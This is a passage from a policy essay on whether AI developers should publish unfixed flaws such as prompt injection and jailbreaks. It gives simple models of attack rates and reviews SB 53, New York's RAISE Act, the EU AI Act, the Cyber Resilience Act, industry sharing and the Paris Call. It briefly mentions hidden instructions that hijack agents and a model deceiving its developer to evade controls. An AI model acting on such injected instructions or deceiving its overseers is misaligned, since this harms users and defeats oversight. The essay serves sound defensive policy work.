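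The last column roughly matches the evidence from ordinary software, where disclosure seems to shorten the typical wait for a patch by about 60%. With a wait that much shorter, publication could raise the rate of attacks by 150% without increasing the total number of attacks, even if no user took precautions. Both honeypot estimates of the increase, 20% and 135%, are below 150%.

If a flaw can't be fixed, the same estimates imply that users would have to cut their exposure by about 17% to offset the smaller rise in attacks, and by about 57% to offset the larger one. These figures combine two uncertain studies from the early 2000s, so they are only a rough guide. But they show why a good case for disclosing ordinary bugs doesn't automatically extend to flaws that stay unfixed.

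The example treats all users as equally exposed, though the people who heed a warning may be the ones who were already careful. It also treats all attacks as equally harmful.

### When attackers find the flaw anyway

Publication increases attacks less if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose attackers know of the flaw with probability *r* if it is kept secret and with certainty if it is published, and those who know of it do equal damage either way. Publication then multiplies expected attacks by 1/*r*. If it cuts exposure by a fraction *u* but doesn't shorten the time the flaw stays open, it reduces harm only when *r* is greater than 1 − *u*. For a 20% cut in exposure, *r* would have to be above 80%, and for a 5% cut, above 95%.

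Those high thresholds favour secrecy for a newly discovered flaw. But the chance that attackers know about it grows over time. If they have a probability *h* of finding it each month, the chance that they have found it after *t* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ. A developer that can't tell whether they have found it should keep the flaw secret while this chance is below 1 − *u*, and publish after that. The table shows how many months of secrecy this rule allows.

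| Attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw | Publication cuts exposure by 20% | Publication cuts exposure by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 months | 58 months |
| 20% | 7 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 4 months |

In this example, an embargo can be worthwhile for quite a long time, but an endless one is never best if attackers have some chance of finding the flaw and publication gives users some protection. Fixed-only disclosure works well if a fix arrives before the time in the table runs out, but if no fix ever comes, it keeps the flaw secret long after secrecy has stopped helping.

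*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* supports the same conclusion with a more formal model, a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In this game, disclosing a vulnerability can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown ones with little effort. AI is making that search easier, though not equally for every flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that most documented discoveries by AI systems are memory-safety flaws, in which a program misuses its computer's memory. Memory-safety flaws made up 17.3% of the vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026. Embargoes on them should probably be shorter than those on flaws that AI tools rarely look for.

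The most important assumption is that attackers who find a flaw in secret do as much damage as attackers who read about it. Bilge and Dumitras found that most of the zero-day attacks they identified hit few computers, which suggests that secret attackers often do less. If secret attackers did only half as much damage, publication would have to cut exposure by more than 50% to be worthwhile, and for many flaws it would never be worthwhile. This is the best remaining argument for long secrecy, but it is weaker if attackers share what they find or if AI lets many of them find the same flaw separately.

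The calculation can also differ between facts about the same flaw. Attackers already know that AI agents are open to prompt injection, so *r* is close to 1 for a notice that gives no further details, and even a small benefit to users justifies publishing it. But attackers may have little chance of finding a particular sentence that defeats a particular safeguard, so *r* for that sentence could stay low for months, and knowing it would hardly help users.

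## What the law requires, and disclosure to a limited circle

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some risks they have not fixed. The reports that developers must publish mostly cover catastrophic risks, while reports on particular incidents and attacks go mainly to public authorities. Often, neither kind of report has to cover an ordinary unfixed flaw such as prompt injection.

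### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

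A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Such a risk counts whether or not the developer has fixed it. But if a hidden instruction can trick an agent into emptying one customer's bank account, that flaw is far below the threshold, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish how often the attack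 works.

The duty to publish also arises when a model is released. If a developer discovers a serious weakness two months later, it does not have to publish a new report unless it substantially modifies the model or releases another. A continuous disclosure rule would require an update.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

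Under this definition, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A law written for catastrophes can therefore exclude an incident that reveals a good deal about how models behave.

The public doesn't see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary of them without naming developers. Large developers also send the Office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

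Under SB 53, developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike the policy behind Anthropic's redacted Risk Report, SB 53 doesn't require developers to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against protecting a trade secret.

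SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer could break this rule by announcing a repair in a way that falsely implied a catastrophic risk was over. For lesser risks, the public has to rely on general consumer law, such as the ban on deceptive practices behind the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry.

### New York's RAISE Act

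New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment that largely rewrote it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the requirement for a public report at release, and the grounds for redaction. It therefore has the same gap for ordinary unfixed flaws.

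The main difference is that developers must report sooner, within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident happened or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can pass them to other agencies. The reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the office's first public summary is due in January 2028.

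Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a customer harmed by an undisclosed risk can't sue under the Act.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

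Under Article 53, a developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. These companies choose many of the safeguards, so it makes sense to tell them about an unfixed weakness. Their customers have no right to the same documents.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report:

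- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code comes closer than the American laws to continuous disclosure, but most of that disclosure goes to the regulator. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the remaining systemic risks acceptable and the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. They update the report when the judgement materially changes, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

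Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A provider must report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An unfixed flaw isn't reportable under this article until it contributes to harm. A provider may also struggle to tell whether a model's advice caused a bad decision.

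The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delays much of this. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those dates because it applies only to high-risk systems.

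The delay also affects Article 13, which will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and any known circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital or employer would then learn about unfixed weaknesses. That is close to what supporters of continuous disclosure want, but the article won't cover a general chatbot that helps someone write emails.

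### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with attacks on products. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes it as covering practically all network-enabled hardware and software. The Act should cover a downloadable AI browser or coding tool, but may not cover a chatbot offered only through a website.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. Under the Act, a mitigating measure also starts the 14-day period, so a developer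 couldn't postpone the final report forever because prompt injection has no complete fix.

An unfixed vulnerability clearly counts, but only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough, so neither Mindgard's report to Cursor nor Parameter's report on ChatGPT's shared links would have triggered the duty by itself. It is also unsettled whether a general susceptibility to prompt injection is one vulnerability or each successful route is a separate one. If each route is separate, a developer could be filing reports every week instead of perhaps just once.

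The Act does more for users than the other rules now in force. A guide by Sorena, a compliance company, lists notifying users among the duties in Article 14. Under that article, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about it and about any steps they can take to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow, the authorities can inform users themselves.

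If nobody is exploiting a vulnerability, the Act does not generally require manufacturers to publish it until it is fixed. From December 2027, they must publish information about it once a security update is available, but they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom, and when | Does an unfixed risk count? | What the public may not see |
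|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | Public at release; state emergency office within 15 days of an incident | Yes, if catastrophic | Redacted passages and all incident reports |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Public at release; state financial regulator within 72 hours of an incident | Yes, if catastrophic | Redacted passages and all incident reports |
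| AI Act and Code, general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Systemic risks and serious incidents | AI Office at release and in updates; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Yes, if systemic | Most of the Model Report and the incident reports |
| AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National authority within 2 to 15 days | Only once it contributes to harm | The incident reports |
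| Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | National response team and ENISA within 24 hours; affected users | Yes, once attackers exploit it | The reports to authorities |

### The dispute over a store of open vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty was controversial because it gives governments a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities. In June 2023, industry associations including DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked legislators to limit the duty to patched vulnerabilities. In October, 56 experts from organisations such as Google, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab signed an open letter, according to the digital rights group EFF, which joined them.

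The letter, published as R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of agencies would have a real-time database of unmitigated vulnerabilities, "creating a tempting target for malicious actors". The signatories argued that even reports without technical details would be dangerous, because a skilled person can reconstruct a vulnerability from knowing that it exists. They also feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance, and that manufacturers would become less willing to hear from researchers if each flaw a researcher reported triggered official notifications.

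They wanted legislators to drop the duty, or else to ban using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, exempt good-faith research, and require a report only within 72 hours of a mitigation becoming public. The last proposal would have turned the duty into a form of fixed-only disclosure, and authorities might never have heard about an exploited flaw that had no mitigation.

Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline and the duty to report unpatched vulnerabilities. They answered the objection mainly by controlling who sees the reports. A manufacturer reports to one national response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, explains that the national team then shares the report with its counterparts in countries where the product is available, unless it has grounds for delay.

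Article 16 makes prompt sharing the default. *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025), from Austria's response team CERT.at, quotes the requirement to pass reports on "without delay" and then discusses when a team might hold one back. The European Commission set out the grounds for delay separately, first in the draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) and then in Delegated Regulation 2026/881, which ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) covers. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit.

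Limiting disclosure to a smaller circle is most necessary when a flaw can't be fixed. The European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2023), by Nicola Danti, who led Parliament's work on the law, proposed changes to the reporting process. Eurosmart (2023), an association of digital security companies, welcomed a "need-to-know principle" for vulnerabilities that nobody can correct or mitigate.

Legislators also addressed part of the researchers' concern. The Act's preamble says that manufacturers need not report vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. But the Act does not explicitly ban using reports for intelligence work, so the researchers' objection on that point remains.

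A report is more likely to leak when more teams receive it. In a hypothetical case where each of 27 national teams had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%. Sending it to only three teams would cut that to about 3%. This calculation leaves out the shared platform, where one break-in could expose many reports at once.

As the critics said, such a store is valuable to attackers. But at least one attacker already uses each reported flaw, so keeping the flaws from the authorities wouldn't make them secret. The danger is that a leak would spread them from a few attackers to many, as disclosure seems to have done for the zero-day vulnerabilities Bilge and Dumitras studied. For AI flaws, this danger depends heavily on what a report contains. Attackers would learn little from a report that an email misled an agent, but a stored jailbreak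 that produces weapons instructions could be worth stealing.

ENISA's Single Reporting Platform is too new for experience with it to settle the dispute. It was not yet running on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026). It was live by mid-September, when Markovic (2026) reported on the launch in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The security company AISLE (2026) announced that it had reviewed the platform's code with AI before the first deadline and would keep checking it. These checks are a reasonable precaution, though AISLE was also advertising its product.

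There seem to be no public data yet on how many reports manufacturers have filed, how often national teams delayed sharing them, or whether any warning prevented an attack. No leak from the platform is publicly known either, but less than three months without a known leak is little evidence that the platform is safe.

### Sharing with competitors and government testers

Reporting to an authority is one form of a third policy, disclosure to a limited circle, in which the developer tells selected people about an unfixed flaw but not the public. The circle can also include competitors, government testers or independent reviewers, and some of these arrangements are voluntary.

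Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Such sharing could help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' products, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass on the reports they receive.

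A competitor can test a reported jailbreak on its own model the same day, without the public learning the method, and may know a better mitigation. Developers outside the Forum, including many small companies and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, don't benefit. Outsiders also can't tell how much the members share, how quickly they share it, or whether the recipients act on it.

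The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading developers' models and safeguards, often before release and with access that ordinary researchers don't have. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports about its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes. Government testers have no product to sell, and they can handle material too dangerous to publish.

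But the institute has no general power to make a developer fix a flaw or delay a release. It also depends on companies for much of its access, which could make it reluctant to criticise them publicly. A private finding therefore puts less pressure on a developer than a published one that customers can act on.

The earlier break-even formula can illustrate the trade-off. Sharing a flaw within a limited circle doesn't cut users' exposure, so it has to help by speeding up the fix. If the chance of a leak raises expected attacks by 5%, the circle has to shorten the time the flaw stays unfixed by only about 5% to reduce harm. That is easy to achieve if members can fix the flaw. If they can't, even a small chance of a leak makes sharing harmful by this measure, unless they can block attacks or protect people in some other way.

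### The Paris Call

In November 2026, governments and companies promised both public disclosure and private alerts in a declaration known as the Paris Call. Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists six countries and ten companies and was still open to new signatories. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

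Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Signatories "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". Read plainly, this commitment includes unfixed risks and isn't limited to catastrophic ones, so it is broader than the duties in SB 53. But it sets no deadline, level of detail or audience. A developer could claim to have kept it by publishing a general warning or briefing a regulator.

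The declaration's section on alerts is more cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control and other early signs of serious harm. They also agree to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The information would pass between companies, between governments, or between the two, and users aren't listed as recipients.

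Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could make developers' results easier to compare, which would help because each company chooses its own test. How much is published will depend on who decides which findings are sensitive. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared risk limits.

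### A parallel from cryptography

A recent case shows how a developer can warn the public about a flaw while sharing the details with only a limited circle. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in AI systems, and have always existed. The models only helped to find them.

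The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to publish and when. They publicly announced that the weaknesses exist, but restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

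The public notice is useful because an organisation can start migrating to a replacement without knowing how the attack works. Systems vulnerable to prompt injection have no such replacement, but dividing the information the same way could still work. A developer could give working attacks to competitors and government testers, and tell users which features are exposed, roughly how often attacks succeed and what to switch off.

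Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that others could. The statement similarly notes that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. The members of a limited circle therefore can't assume that only they know about a weakness.

### What users still lack

Disclosing a flaw to a limited circle is better than telling nobody, because somebody outside the company can check its account, warn other developers or help mitigate the flaw. This is probably the best available policy for a working jailbreak that gives weapons instructions.

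But a confidential report to a regulator doesn't make a browser agent's users any safer. Without knowing about the flaw, they may leave the agent logged in to their bank, and a company choosing between two agents can't take the report into account. The circle can also keep a flaw secret indefinitely, since most of these arrangements set no date by which members must tell the public.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a public summary for safeguards. A similar summary for unfixed flaws would make users less dependent on the limited circle told about them. It could state the likely effects, the features affected, the precautions users can take and the date of the next update. The Cyber Resilience Act requires something similar once attackers exploit a vulnerability, but for most other unfixed flaws in AI products, users depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.
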